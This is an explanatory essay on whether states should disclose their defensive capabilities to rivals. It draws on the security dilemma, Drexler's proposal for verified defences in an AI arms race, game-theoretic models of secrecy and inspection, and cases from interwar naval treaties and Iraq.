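# Disclosing defensive capabilities: when reassurance shows a rival where the gaps are

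## Why would a state hide a defence that threatens nobody?

Defensive disclosure means letting a rival learn something about one's defences. A government can publish figures, demonstrate a system, admit inspectors or share data from its sensors. It usually does so to reassure the rival that its forces are not a threat. Arms control scholars have studied such disclosure for decades. It has drawn new attention because some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) want great powers to leave an AI arms race by building defences that each side can check.

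States closely guard the details of their purely defensive systems, though they would seem to lose nothing by showing them. Anti-aircraft missiles do nothing to a neighbour whose aircraft stay at home, and letting the neighbour look at them might make it calmer. *Defense Transparency* (Lindsay, 2011) proposes a definition of transparency meant to build trust between states, but even this definition lets governments keep their tactics and the technical details of their weapons secret. The paper also describes a standoff in which American officials said they could not trust China without more transparency, and Chinese officials replied that they could not be transparent without more trust.

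A state may hide a defensive system because the system is less defensive than the state claims. But a state acting in good faith may also want secrecy, because defences have gaps (places, times or types of attack against which they are weak), and a visitor checking that a system is defensive may learn what those gaps are.

### The security dilemma

Reassurance is valuable because of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. The standard account is political scientist Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). No authority can enforce promises between states, so each must protect itself, and much of what it buys to do so can also hurt others. One of Jervis's examples is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet that strong could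 also threaten Germany's trade and colonies, whatever the British intended.

Jervis uses game theory to work out when states can still cooperate. He puts most weight on what a state loses if it cooperates and the other side does not. A state that could survive that loss can wait to see what its rival does, but one that could not has to arm heavily and may feel it has to attack at the first sign of trouble. He thinks inspection helps when each side is willing to cooperate as long as it expects the other to.

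He then asks when one state's gain in security has to be another's loss, and says the answer depends on two variables. The first is the balance between offence and defence. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own. This balance depends partly on money. If a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of attacking forces, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race settles down. The balance also depends on timing. If striking first with the forces both sides already have gives an advantage, a crisis pushes even peaceful governments towards war.

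The second variable is whether an observer can tell defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones. Jervis thinks a clear difference nearly abolishes the security dilemma, while an advantage for the defence only eases it. Peaceful states could recognise each other by what they buy. They would have warning of aggression, since an aggressor must first acquire offensive weapons, and a ban on those weapons would be an obvious treaty to sign.

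Combining the variables gives four possible worlds. In the worst, offence has the advantage and nobody can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one; Jervis thinks Europe before 1914 came near it. In the best, defence has the advantage and its weapons look different from an attacker's. He says the same years would have belonged there if governments had understood their own technology. Trenches and machine guns already favoured the defender, but generals and ministers believed the opposite and planned for quick offensives. This is probably the best historical argument for showing defences to a rival, because a strong defence cannot calm anyone if the other side does not believe in it.

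Offensive and defensive postures are hard to tell apart in practice. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said between the wars that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis accepts that many cases have no answer but offers some rules of thumb. A system that cannot move is defensive, because it cannot enter anyone else's territory. Weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, and he compares them to the concealed weapons that many countries ban. A government that applied the second rule would take a rival's secrecy as a bad sign. But the rule fits some defences poorly. A minefield cannot move, so it is defensive by the first rule, yet it works better when the attacker does not know where the mines are.

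### Drexler's proposal for verified defences

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, has built a proposal on Jervis's best case. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), he expects advanced AI to expand what he calls implementation capacity, the ability to design, develop and deploy complex systems quickly and at scale. Rival powers could then coordinate a rapid build-up of defensive systems and verify each other's. He suggests that they keep competing for now while they prepare the plans, and switch when the risks of the race become plain.

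Drexler argues that defence can win on quantity if states can build defences in enormous numbers and verification keeps attacking forces limited. This does not require a technology that inherently favours the defender. He calls the idea of "defense-dominant technologies" misleading because it assumes that both sides field offensive and defensive forces on roughly the same scale. His later synthesis, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, refers to verifiably defensive systems "at scales that make offense pointless". He describes a class of systems rather than a particular design, so it is difficult to say how much an inspector would have to see.

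In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler (2025) presents the choice facing two powers as a payoff matrix. Each cell lists power A's payoff first and power B's second.

| | B cooperates | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | +95, +95 | −100, +100 |
| **A seeks domination** | +100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

The question marks stand for a race whose outcome nobody can predict. Domination scores only 5 points more than cooperation because Drexler expects AI to create so much wealth that a larger share of it hardly matters. He thinks states would choose cooperation if they were well informed and confident of each other. He argues that they do not consider it because they believe a stable defence is technically impossible. Since no state will accept subordination either, they see the race as the only realistic option.

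Drexler presents the matrix as stylised, so the exact numbers should not carry much weight. Taken at face value, they describe a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. If B cooperates, A gets 100 by seeking domination and 95 by cooperating. If B seeks domination, A loses 100 by cooperating, but by seeking domination too it gets an even chance of winning or losing the race, which is worth zero on average. Good information alone is therefore not enough to make the two powers cooperate. The loss of 100 also has to be removed, which is the purpose of the defences. A power whose defences would hold against a treacherous rival can wait and see, like Jervis's resilient state.

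Drexler lists three obstacles to the transition. Decision makers may not understand that the cooperative outcome is feasible. Military and political institutions have organised themselves around winning. And each side fears that the other will exploit its moves towards cooperation. He recommends pressure, preferably through warnings about where the race leads, with threats held in reserve. He adds that if a rival understands that mutual security is feasible and still rejects it, the refusal is a sign of possible hostile intent.

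A state's refusal to let others verify its defences is weak evidence of aggression if showing those defences can weaken them. A peaceful government might accept everything Drexler says about feasibility and still refuse verification because it fears what the verifiers would learn. Its rival could not distinguish this refusal from an aggressor's, and would arm in response.

Drexler recognises that states have secrets worth keeping. He wants verification to rest on structured transparency, which means technical and institutional controls over who can learn what, when, and for what purpose. The term comes from *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020), and Drexler argues for using such controls between states in *Security without Dystopia* (2024). A footnote at the end of his *Coercive Cooperation* adds that "uncertainty is sometimes stabilizing"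 and that the obverse of structured transparency is "tailored opacity". He does not develop either remark. The first may mean that an attacker who cannot tell whether an attack would succeed has a reason not to try it. The second follows because any arrangement that fixes what a rival may see also fixes what it may not. He does not say which facts about a defence a state should reveal and which it should hide.

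### Six things a state can disclose

The objection to Drexler's plan is that a rival has to learn about a defence to verify it, and some of what it learns may help it attack. Collateral information is whatever an observer learns beyond the fact that the disclosure was meant to establish. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) treats a similar tension as the main obstacle to arms control in general. The tension would be especially damaging for defences. If verification exposed the gaps in a defence, the defending state would lose more if it were betrayed, and Jervis thinks the size of that loss drives the security dilemma most strongly. It would also put the loss of 100 back into Drexler's matrix.

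The objection is not obviously right, since secrecy may protect less than states suppose. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) recount in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* that computer security researchers have for decades resisted the belief that hiding how a system works keeps it safe. The risk of disclosure depends largely on which facts a state reveals. Lindsay, borrowing from Teo Chee Hean, then Singapore's defence minister, distinguishes between information about capabilities, information about intentions, and continuing contact that makes both believable. For defences, "capabilities" is too broad a category because it covers facts with very different consequences, so it helps to separate a defence's existence, purpose, total capacity, performance, location and gaps.

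A hypothetical country wants to reassure its eastern neighbour about its own air defences. The table lists what the country could tell the neighbour under each heading.

| Kind of disclosure | What the country would reveal |
|---|---|
| Existence | It has an air-defence network. |
| Purpose | The network protects its own cities and air bases. |
| Total capacity | It has 30 batteries with 24 ready missiles each, 720 in all. |
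| Performance | A missile reaches 40 km and hits a jet nine times in ten. |
| Location | The coordinates of every battery and radar. |
| Gaps | In one northern valley, hills hide low-flying aircraft from the radar. |

The neighbour can probably see that the network exists, but it wants to know what the network is for. Jervis points out that anti-aircraft weapons seem obviously defensive, since they have to wait for the other side's aircraft to come to them, but that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences that covered the battlefield. So the neighbour has reason to worry that these missiles might one day protect an invading army.

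Physical facts can settle this, whereas a statement of purpose does little because an aggressor would make the same one. If the batteries stand on fixed concrete mounts at least 150 km from the border, missiles with a range of 40 km cannot protect troops on the far side. The neighbour needs to know the missiles' range, roughly where the batteries are and that they cannot move, but not the hit rate, the coordinates or the valley.

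An attacker reads the same list differently. If crews fire two missiles at each target, the network's 720 missiles can engage 360 targets before it reloads, so an attacker who knows only the total has to plan for hundreds of aircraft or drones. At the listed hit rate, only one attacker in a hundred gets past a pair of missiles if the two shots miss independently, and publishing that rate might well deter an attack. Locations, however, help the attacker. If no two batteries cover the same ground and he knows which one guards an air base, he has to exhaust only 24 missiles, and the thirteenth drone meets no defence. If he knows about the valley, he may need only one aircraft.

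In this example, the facts that are most dangerous to disclose are also the least reassuring. The neighbour cannot learn from the coordinates or the valley whether the network could support an invasion. If the facts always divided this clearly, the country could reassure its neighbour at almost no risk by publishing the first few and withholding the rest.

One reason is that verifying a defence can reveal sensitive details, even if the facts being checked are harmless to disclose. The neighbour has no more reason to believe a declared range of 40 km than a declared purpose, and according to Lindsay, transparency requires signals that are hard to fake. But an inspector who visits a battery to confirm that it is bolted down also learns where it is, and may notice which way the radar faces.

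The other difficulty arises when the neighbour relies on nuclear retaliation to keep itself safe. Jervis notes that defences then count as offensive, because a state that could shield its own population from retaliation would be free to attack. The neighbour therefore wants evidence that its missiles would get through. A low total of interceptors may provide it if the neighbour has many times more missiles. Where the numbers are closer, the neighbour will ask how well the interceptors perform and what they cannot stop, and an attacker would want the same information.

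## When does knowing about a defence help the attacker?

Information about a defence helps an attacker only if it changes whether or where he strikes. Much of the theory comes from American terrorism research done after 2001, which modelled a government protecting many targets against an attacker who picks one. In some of these models the government does best by publishing its whole defence, and in others by hiding most of it. A small example helps show how both can be right.

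### Two sites, one attack

A state defends two sites, each worth 100 to both the state and its rival. An attack would succeed 20% of the time at the stronger site and 60% of the time at the weaker one. The rival can make one attack. If he knows which site is weaker, he strikes it and expects to gain 60. If he knows only that the two success rates average 40%, he has no reason to prefer either site and expects to gain 40.

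Suppose an attack costs him 50. If the state publishes only the average, it deters him, because his expected gain is only 40. If it publishes the detail, it invites an attack, because his expected gain is 60, even though the defences are the same. The table shows what happens at other costs.

| Cost of an attack | Rival knows only the average | Rival knows both figures |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | He picks a site at random; the state expects to lose 40 | He strikes the weaker site; the state expects to lose 60 |
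| Between 40 and 60 | No attack | He strikes the weaker site; the state expects to lose 60 |
| Above 60 | No attack | No attack |

Secrecy saves the state 20 in the top row, 60 in the middle row and nothing in the bottom row. A rival who expects heavy retaliation may well belong in the bottom row, where publishing both figures would do no harm.

The rival may attack without being certain which site is weaker. If he thinks a particular site is the weaker one with probability q, he expects to gain 60q + 20(1 − q) = 20 + 40q by striking it. This exceeds the attack's cost of 50 once q is above 0.75, so a hint that makes him slightly more than 75% sure would lead him to attack, just as publication would. An inspector might provide such a hint by reporting which way a radar faced.

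The state may also be able to move guards or interceptors from the stronger site to the weaker one. If it does so until an attack has a 40% chance of success at either site, secrecy loses its value. Knowing the details helped the rival only because one site was weaker than the average. Now, even if he knows exactly how well each site is defended, he expects to gain 40 wherever he strikes, the same as when he knew only the average.

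The example assumes a single attack, a rival that believes the average, and a one-for-one exchange of protection between the sites. Changing any of these assumptions can change the conclusion.

If the rival can hit both sites with one large strike, he expects to gain 80 from it and does not care which site is weaker. He wants to know the average across the sites, because it determines whether the gain exceeds the 70 he gives up to launch the strike. So a state that fears a mass attack may have reason to hide totals that it could safely show to a lone raider.

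The rival also has to believe the average. A state whose true average was 55% would like to announce 40% as well, so the announcement alone proves little. *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019) studies a similar problem with claims about the ability to retaliate, which a defender can make freely and an attacker cannot check. It finds no equilibrium in which defenders always reveal their true capability, because if attackers believed such claims, every defender would claim to be strong. In some equilibria, partly informative signals can still deter some attacks, but a state that relies on a published average will usually need a way to prove it. The average can also reveal detail, since a rival who already knew the 20% figure could work out the 60%.

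The remaining assumption is that each percentage point of protection given up at the stronger site adds one point at the weaker site. Suppose the weaker site lies behind hills, and the state has to give up four points to gain one. Equalizing the two sites then leaves both at 52%, and a rival whose cost of attack is 50 will strike either of them. The state would do better to leave the defences unequal and keep quiet about which site is weaker. Secrecy is therefore most valuable when closing a gap would take a lot of protection away from the other site.

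### Reinforcements that reveal a weak site

A rival also watches what the state builds, and may infer from a new radar where the old defences were poor. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, analyses this problem as a signalling game, in which one player acts on private knowledge and the other tries to infer that knowledge from the action. The defender knows how vulnerable each site is and moves first, dividing its resources among the sites. The attacker sees the division but not the vulnerabilities, and then decides where to strike. Spending more on a weak site reduces the damage from an attack there, but the attacker may infer from the spending that the site is weak and so become more likely to strike it.

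The two sites can illustrate this if the state acquires a mobile radar and the rival is certain to attack one of them. A radar stationed full-time at either site cuts an attack's success rate there by 10 points. If the state always sends the radar to the weaker site, the success rate there falls from 60% to 50%, but the rival attacks wherever the radar is and the state expects to lose 50. If the radar spends half its time at each site, the success rates are 55% and 15%. The rival cannot tell which site is weaker, so he picks at random and the state expects to lose only 35.

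Powell finds that the defender generally does best to hide the weakness when an extra unit of resources would do no more good at more vulnerable sites than elsewhere. The defender then allocates its resources the same way whatever the vulnerabilities are, which game theorists call pooling.

If more vulnerable sites are easier to protect, the defender may do better to reinforce them openly. If the radar cuts the success rate at the weaker site by 40 points instead of 10, stationing it there full-time brings both sites to 20%, and the state expects to lose 20 even though the rival knows where the radar is. If the state split the radar's time equally between the sites to keep its location secret, the rates would be 40% and 15%, and the state would expect to lose 27.5.

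Powell's result suggests that inspections can weaken a state's defences even when there are no spies or careless inspectors. A rival allowed to count the batteries at every site can use any change in the count to infer where the gaps are. The defending state may then leave a known gap open to avoid revealing it. If the rival could not see where reinforcements went, the state could put them where they were most useful.

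### Defences that work better in public

Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, conclude that a defender prefers its allocation to be public rather than secret. Bier (2005) explains the model in a less technical report with the same title. As in Powell's game, the defender divides its resources and the attacker then chooses a site. But here the attacker sees exactly how well the defender has protected every site, while the defender does not know how much the attacker values each one.

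An attack on site *i* succeeds with probability *p*, which falls as the defender spends more there. Success is worth *a* to the attacker and causes the defender a loss of *d*. The two values can differ. For example, a famous monument may attract a terrorist more than its economic importance would suggest. The attacker strikes the site where *a* × *p* is highest. If attacking also brings him a loss of *K*, he strikes only when this product exceeds *K*. Bier includes expected retaliation and lost foreign aid in *K*, so a government can raise it by means other than guarding targets.

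The argument for publicity is that a defender gains nothing by hiding its allocation, because in equilibrium the attacker correctly works out what a sensible defender would have done. Announcing also lets the defender steer the attacker by choosing a different allocation. If he sees that the most valuable sites are well protected, he may attack something less valuable or give up.

To steer the attacker, a defender may leave a minor site unprotected, and may even turn down a free improvement to one site if the improvement would push the attacker towards a site whose loss would hurt more. In computer security, *Risks and Benefits of Signaling Information System Characteristics to Strategic Attackers* (Cremonini and Nizovtsev, 2009) finds that well-protected targets can deter attackers by signalling how well protected they are, because attackers who want money tend to look for easier victims.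 A state probably gains less from such signalling than a company does, because a thief can rob another company, but a government with a territorial dispute is unlikely to attack a different neighbour just because that neighbour has weaker air defences.

The argument also assumes that the defender has allocated its resources well. Bier notes that a defender that had protected unimportant sites and neglected valuable ones might prefer secrecy. Real defences are often misallocated in this way. Bier's example is American homeland security spending, in which a formula guaranteed every state 0.75% of the preparedness grants regardless of risk, and a critic complained that Wyoming received more per head than New York. Governments that inherit defences shaped by old plans and local politics will have gaps that nobody chose. They would have to fix the worst of these before they could benefit from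 publicity as the model describes.

### Defences that come in whole units

Bier and her co-authors also assume in their model that a defender can divide protection as finely as it likes, and that the first dollar spent at each site does the most good. Bier uses air marshals, the armed officers who travel on some passenger flights, to show what happens when these assumptions don't hold. If a government could put a fraction of a marshal on every flight, it might do well to spread them out and say so. Because it can't, a government without the money to cover every flight does better to hide which flights have a marshal.

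This has the same structure as the two-site example. Suppose a hijacking succeeds 20% of the time on a flight with a marshal and 60% of the time on a flight without one. If there are two flights and one marshal, a hijacker who does not know where the marshal is expects the average, 40%. The government cannot split one marshal between the flights to protect them equally, but it can choose his flight at random and keep the choice secret, or hire another marshal.

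In *Secrecy in Defensive Allocations as a Strategy for Achieving More Cost-Effective Attacker Deterrence*, Dighe, Zhuang and Bier (2009) consider partial secrecy, in which the defender discloses its total investment but hides which targets it has protected and how. The attacker then decides whether and where to strike. They find that partial secrecy can deter the attacker at a lower cost than full disclosure.

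Hiding which sites are defended can greatly reduce the number a state needs to defend. Take ten sites, each worth 100, where an attack costs 50 and succeeds 20% of the time at a defended site and 60% of the time at an undefended one. The rival needs a success rate of 50% to break even. If he can see which sites are defended, the state has to defend all ten, because he would attack any site it left out. If he knows only how many are defended, the state needs to defend just three, which lowers the average success rate to 48% and deters him. With two defended sites, the average would be 52% and he would attack.

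This cheap form of deterrence depends on keeping the locations secret. If the list of defended sites leaks, the other seven immediately become worth attacking, whereas a state that had defended all ten would lose nothing. The rival also has to believe that three sites really are defended. A state could announce three defences and build none, so it would need to prove the total without revealing the locations.

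### Why the models disagree

| Model | Order of moves | What each side knows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell | Defender allocates; attacker sees the allocation and chooses a site | Only the defender knows how vulnerable each site is | Defender usually hides weak sites, but may reinforce them openly if they are easier to protect |
| Bier and colleagues | Defender allocates; attacker sees the allocation and chooses a site | Attacker knows how well protected each site is; only he knows how much he values it | Defender prefers a public allocation |
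| Dighe and colleagues | Defender allocates; attacker decides whether and where to strike | Attacker knows the total investment but not which sites it protects | Hiding the allocation can deter at lower cost |

Powell and Bier's team use the same order of moves but reach different conclusions because they give the private information to different players. In the model of Bier and her co-authors, the attacker already knows how likely he is to succeed at each site, so reinforcing a site cannot reveal a weakness to him. In Powell's model, the attacker does not know this and wants to find out. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010), in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, make the same distinction, citing earlier work by Zhuang and Bier. A defender with no private information should always prefer truthful disclosure, while one with private information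 may strictly prefer secrecy or deception. They also interpret Powell's pooling as a form of secrecy.

The result from Dighe and her co-authors depends more on what the defender can do about an uneven defence. It matters most when protection comes in large units and the state cannot afford enough of them, as with air-defence batteries, warships and large radars. A state with such equipment is also likely to know things about its performance that a rival does not. Both are reasons for some secrecy, at least until the state has had time to strengthen its weakest sites.

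All of these models leave out reassurance, the benefit that usually leads a state to consider disclosure. Their attacker holds back only if an attack would not benefit him. He never attacks out of fear, so reassuring him has no value. He also cannot negotiate over what he will see, as rival states do in the bargaining model of arms control. The models therefore help to estimate how much disclosure harms a state, but are of little use in judging whether the reassurance is worth that harm.

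They also assume that the defender already knows its own gaps. Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, examine what happens when a government and a terrorist group are both still looking for those gaps. Publishing general technical information speeds up both searches. It helps the government on balance if researchers and companies can find and repair gaps faster than the terrorists can exploit them. In one of their cases, two researchers used published performance figures for fingerprint readers to study an American system for identifying known terrorists at the border. They found that people could evade it by reducing the quality of their fingerprints. Taking prints from more fingers when the quality was poor would improve the system even if terrorists knew exactly how it worked. The government was adopting a version of this change.

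This is a good argument for letting one's own experts examine a defence, but a much weaker one for showing it to a rival, who has no reason to report what he finds. Shapiro and Siegel think governments can often disclose a known weakness to only the people who need to repair it. They are less hopeful about unknown weaknesses, because officials may not know which experts to ask. Wider publication may still be worthwhile in those cases, though the rival will read it too.

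### When states reveal secret capabilities

Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?* (winter 2019/20), consider a similar choice faced by states that compete for a long time without fighting. They study clandestine capabilities, meaning military advantages that depend on secrecy. A state that reveals one may help its rival find a countermeasure, but the rival can't be impressed by a capability it doesn't know about. Green and Long argue that long peacetime competition gives states more reasons to reveal these capabilities, whereas most earlier scholars thought they had few.

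They conclude that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could duplicate it and when they doubt that the rival could counter it. A state loses less from a countermeasure if it has another way of doing the same job, and disclosure does less damage if the rival cannot counter the capability. A capability that meets both conditions can deter for years after the rival learns of it.

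These conditions suggest that the country with 720 anti-aircraft missiles should publish the total. The neighbour might respond by buying hundreds more drones, but that is expensive and the country can buy more missiles. It is harder to decide whether to disclose a secret sensor that detects supposedly invisible aircraft. Knowing about the sensor could deter the neighbour from an air attack, but it might be useless once his engineers had studied it. The conditions clearly favour keeping secret the valley that the radar cannot see into, because the neighbour could exploit it at almost no cost and hearing about it would not make him think the country any stronger.

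States may also reveal information to mislead. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* sets out a framework for deciding what the United States should show its competitors and when. Hiding a system can delay a rival's response, while revealing part of one can lead the rival to spend money countering a capability it only partly understands. This may be a sensible way to compete, but it makes disclosure less useful for reassurance. A rival that knows the other side publishes information to mislead has good reason to doubt whatever that side publishes about its defences.

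### What the attacker learns by testing

A rival can also test a defence for himself, for example by flying aircraft close to a border or scanning a computer network. Each test gives him evidence about the gaps, even if the state discloses nothing.

In the two-site example, suppose the rival can send cheap drones, and that a drone gets through as often as a real attack would succeed. He starts with no idea which site is weaker. If he sends one drone to a site and it gets through, he becomes 75% sure that site is the weaker one, just enough for an attack that costs 50 to break even. If a second drone also gets through, he becomes 90% sure and expects an attack there to gain him 56 before costs. If the site stops both drones, he becomes 80% sure that the other site is weaker and expects an attack on that one to gain him 52 before costs.

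Both drones get through, or both fail, 60% of the time, so two tests are more likely than not to make an attack worthwhile, even though the state has published only the average. The two tests must cost less than 2 in total, because they raise the rival's expected profit by only that much. But if he keeps testing with enough drones, he comes close to the profit of 10 he would have made if the state had published both figures.

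He learns this quickly because the sites are so different. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz work through a case in which he learns more slowly. Their attacker faces a single defender over two periods and starts out 90% sure that it is weak. An attack succeeds one time in three against a weak defender and one time in five against a strong one. After a failed attack, the probability that the defender is weak is

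(0.9 × 2/3) ÷ (0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 4/5) = 0.60 ÷ 0.68,

or about 0.88. After a successful attack it rises to about 0.94, which the authors round down to 0.93. One attack barely changes his mind, because weak and strong defenders produce similar results. Large gaps are the most valuable ones to hide, but they are also the ones that testing finds soonest.

In the same model, secrecy can deter an attack by signalling that the defender is strong. A successful attack is worth 20 to the attacker, so he expects 6.67 from attacking a weak defender and 4 from attacking a strong one. When an attack costs 4, the strong defender pays a small cost to hide its defences in the first period and the weak one does not. The attacker therefore infers from secrecy that the defender is strong, and does not attack it in the second period. When an attack costs 6, the weak defender has more reason to imitate the strong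 one and hides its defences a third of the time. Secrecy then leaves the attacker 75% sure that the defender is weak, so he expects 6 from attacking, equal to the cost of the attack.

This result is probably weak evidence about cases outside the model, because several equilibria are often possible and the authors pick one with the highest combined payoff for attacker and defender, which they admit may be unrealistic between enemies. It does show that a rival need not take secrecy as a sign of weakness, since his inference depends on which kinds of defender he expects to be secretive.

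Secrecy also lasts only while the attacker cannot check what he was told. If he can see at the start of each period how the defender protected itself in the previous one, secrecy or deception can help for at most one period. Zhuang and his co-authors find a case in which a defender deceives him in both periods of their model when he can see neither past defences nor the results of past attacks.

A state can make a rival's old tests useless by moving its defences. If it chooses at random each night which three of its ten sites to defend, the rival learns nothing about tonight's choice from a drone that got through last night. Defences fixed in concrete may have few secrets left to disclose after years of testing. Jervis also considers them the most clearly defensive. The locations of mobile batteries can stay secret for much longer, but a neighbour has more reason to worry that the batteries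 will one day advance with an army.

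## Why do states refuse inspections that would reassure their rivals?

Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control centres on reassurance, which the models in the previous section leave out. They ask why rivals rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though arming is expensive (military budgets took about 2.2% of world output in 2016) and rivals could often reach the same political settlement by negotiating and save the money.

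The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state can let inspectors in. With enough access, inspectors would catch any cheating quickly, and neither side would have to trust the other. The usual explanation doesn't tell us why a state that does not plan to cheat would still keep inspectors out.

### How much openness is enough, and how much is safe

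In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states have a dispute. The host could build new weapons, and the observer wants to prevent this. In each round the observer either takes a costly step, such as bombing, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, or offers a settlement. The host decides whether to admit monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it secretly decides whether to start arming. An attempt to arm may fail, and the observer is more likely to detect a failed attempt if the host has admitted monitoring.

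Inspectors may also see where the host's forces are weak, which would improve the observer's prospects in a war and worsen the host's. In the model's online appendix, a host without a deal keeps inspectors out even though both sides already know it is arming. Its only reason for doing so is to avoid helping the observer in a war.

This can prevent a deal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a lasting peace is worth 1,000 to the two states together. A war would destroy 50, leaving 500 for the observer and 450 for the host. In any round, the host can spend 2 on a secret weapons programme with a 10% chance of success. If the programme succeeded, the host could expect 790.

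A deal first has to stop the host from cheating. The programme offers a 10% chance of gaining 340, so after its cost it is worth 32. The observer can reward the host for complying with at most the 50 that peace saves. The host loses this reward if the programme succeeds, because the new weapons soon become obvious, or if it fails and the observer detects it. If the observer detects a failed attempt with probability *t*, the host will comply when

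(0.1 + 0.9*t*) × 50 ≥ 32,

which means that *t* must be at least 0.6. If satellites and spies already give the observer that chance, the two states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, with no inspectors. Otherwise the host has to open up until *t* reaches 0.6.

The deal also has to stop the observer from exploiting what it sees. The host could expel the inspectors and arm openly. That option is worth 482 to the host, based on a 10% chance of 790 and a 90% chance of 450, minus 2 for doing so. The host will not accept a deal worth less than that, which leaves at most 518 for the observer. Without inspections, the observer expects 500 from a war. If its inspectors learn enough to raise this above 518, it will prefer war to any deal the host would accept.

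Suppose the observer's prospects pass 518 once *t* rises above 0.5. The host must allow 0.6 to prove that it is complying but can safely allow only 0.5, so there is no deal, even though both states know that a war would waste 50. Now suppose engineers filter what the inspectors see, for example with a sensor that reports only whether a banned weapon is present. If this raises the safe level to 0.7, any level between 0.6 and 0.7 will work. (The example ignores discounting, and treats 0.6 as fixed although it would shift a little as inspections changed what each side expected from war.)

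Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections reveal nothing the observer could use in a war, some level of inspection always makes a deal possible, however tempted the host is to cheat. Part of the obstacle is therefore that the observer cannot credibly promise not to use what it learns.

The danger of an inspection depends on what else inspectors would find at the sites they visit. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the uranium or plutonium for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning this material into weapons. Production is slow and happens in a few large plants, while weapons work is small, quick and easy to disguise as ordinary explosives testing. To verify the second ban, inspectors might have to visit many military bases. A state that controls its press and factories also has more secrets to lose than one where much of what inspectors would learn is already public.

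### What changes when the host is showing a defence

A state being inspected under an arms limit usually wants to prove that it does not have something. The secrets at risk often concern other equipment at the same site, so filtering what inspectors see can protect those secrets without hiding the evidence of compliance. But inspectors checking a defence look directly at the system whose gaps an attacker wants to find.

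Filtering what inspectors see can still work if a neighbour only wants to know that anti-aircraft missiles cannot cover an invasion, because their range and fixed mounts are enough to show this. It fails if the neighbour wants to know whether its own nuclear missiles would get through, because the fact that would reassure it is the gap in the defences. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) calls the trade-off "immutable" when the information that verifies an agreement also creates the vulnerability. Its example is an agreement that requires a state to reveal the locations of its military bases, which also gives the other side a list of targets.

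Defences can also violate Coe and Vaynman's assumption that monitoring never reveals anything that helps the host in a conflict. They assume this because a state would already have published any such information. But a host proves little by announcing that its defences are strong, whereas inspectors could confirm the claim and make an attack look less attractive. More openness might therefore make a host with strong defences safer. It would make a state with weak defences less safe, but if states with strong defences welcomed inspectors, refusing them would also reveal that state's weakness.

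There is little direct evidence about inspections of defences. The closest case in Coe and Vaynman's work concerns biological weapons. Their appendix cites a history of the Soviet programme by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, according to which the United States opposed stronger monitoring of the ban on these weapons in 1991. Investigators had by then discovered an enormous Soviet programme, and routine inspections would have let Americans into Russian biodefence facilities. The history attributes the US decision mainly to a desire to protect its own biodefence programme. This supports the idea that a state may hide defensive work even when it badly wants to see a rival's. It is weaker evidence that states refuse inspections to hide gaps in their defences, since biodefence laboratories handle dangerous organisms and a government might also fear that inspectors would mistake legitimate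 research for weapons work.

### Britain's bare cupboard

The great powers limited large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, but could not agree on limits for armies and air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to how easily states could monitor each other without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear of any new one. But civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, and conscription let a country expand its army at short notice. France wanted inspections to make sure Germany remained weaker.

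British officials resisted inspections, and in 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how small its stocks of war material were. In some respects these stocks had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which Britain could accept only as long as other countries did not know. The following year the First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister responsible for the navy, spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials similarly feared that inspections would let Japan learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

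The British records are good evidence that officials feared disclosure, because the officials were writing to each other and had little reason to invent an excuse. But the model does not fully explain their fears. Britain had guaranteed France against German attack under the Locarno treaty. Besides worrying about helping an enemy, ministers thought France would lose faith in the guarantee if it saw how weak Britain's forces were. A state considering whether to show its defences to a rival may have the same problem with allies it has promised to protect.

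Coe and Vaynman's argument also depends on inspections having been able to reassure France. They cite the Allied inspectors who supervised German disarmament after the First World War, and British and French officials who believed that this supervision had worked. Keiger (2006), who compares these inspections with those in Iraq after 1991, is much less positive. He argues that both inspection regimes lasted barely seven years and lacked their own intelligence and verification capabilities, which let the inspected governments defy them. If he is right, a general disarmament treaty might have failed even if Britain had accepted full inspections, because France could not have relied on the inspectors in Germany.

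The period gives little reason to hope that states will agree more easily about defensive weapons. In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman report little sign in the records they examined that governments limited warships because they saw them as offensive. Negotiators did discuss the distinction, but each state tended to argue that the weapons it relied on most were defensive. Coe and Vaynman add that rivals may want to limit defences too, just to save money.

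### Saddam Hussein's palaces

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. As the Arms Control Association explains, Resolution 687 placed the burden of proof on Iraq. It had to declare its programmes, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and a special UN commission, UNSCOM, were to check the declarations. Iraq repeatedly obstructed the inspectors. After the American-led invasion of 2003, investigators found that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996.

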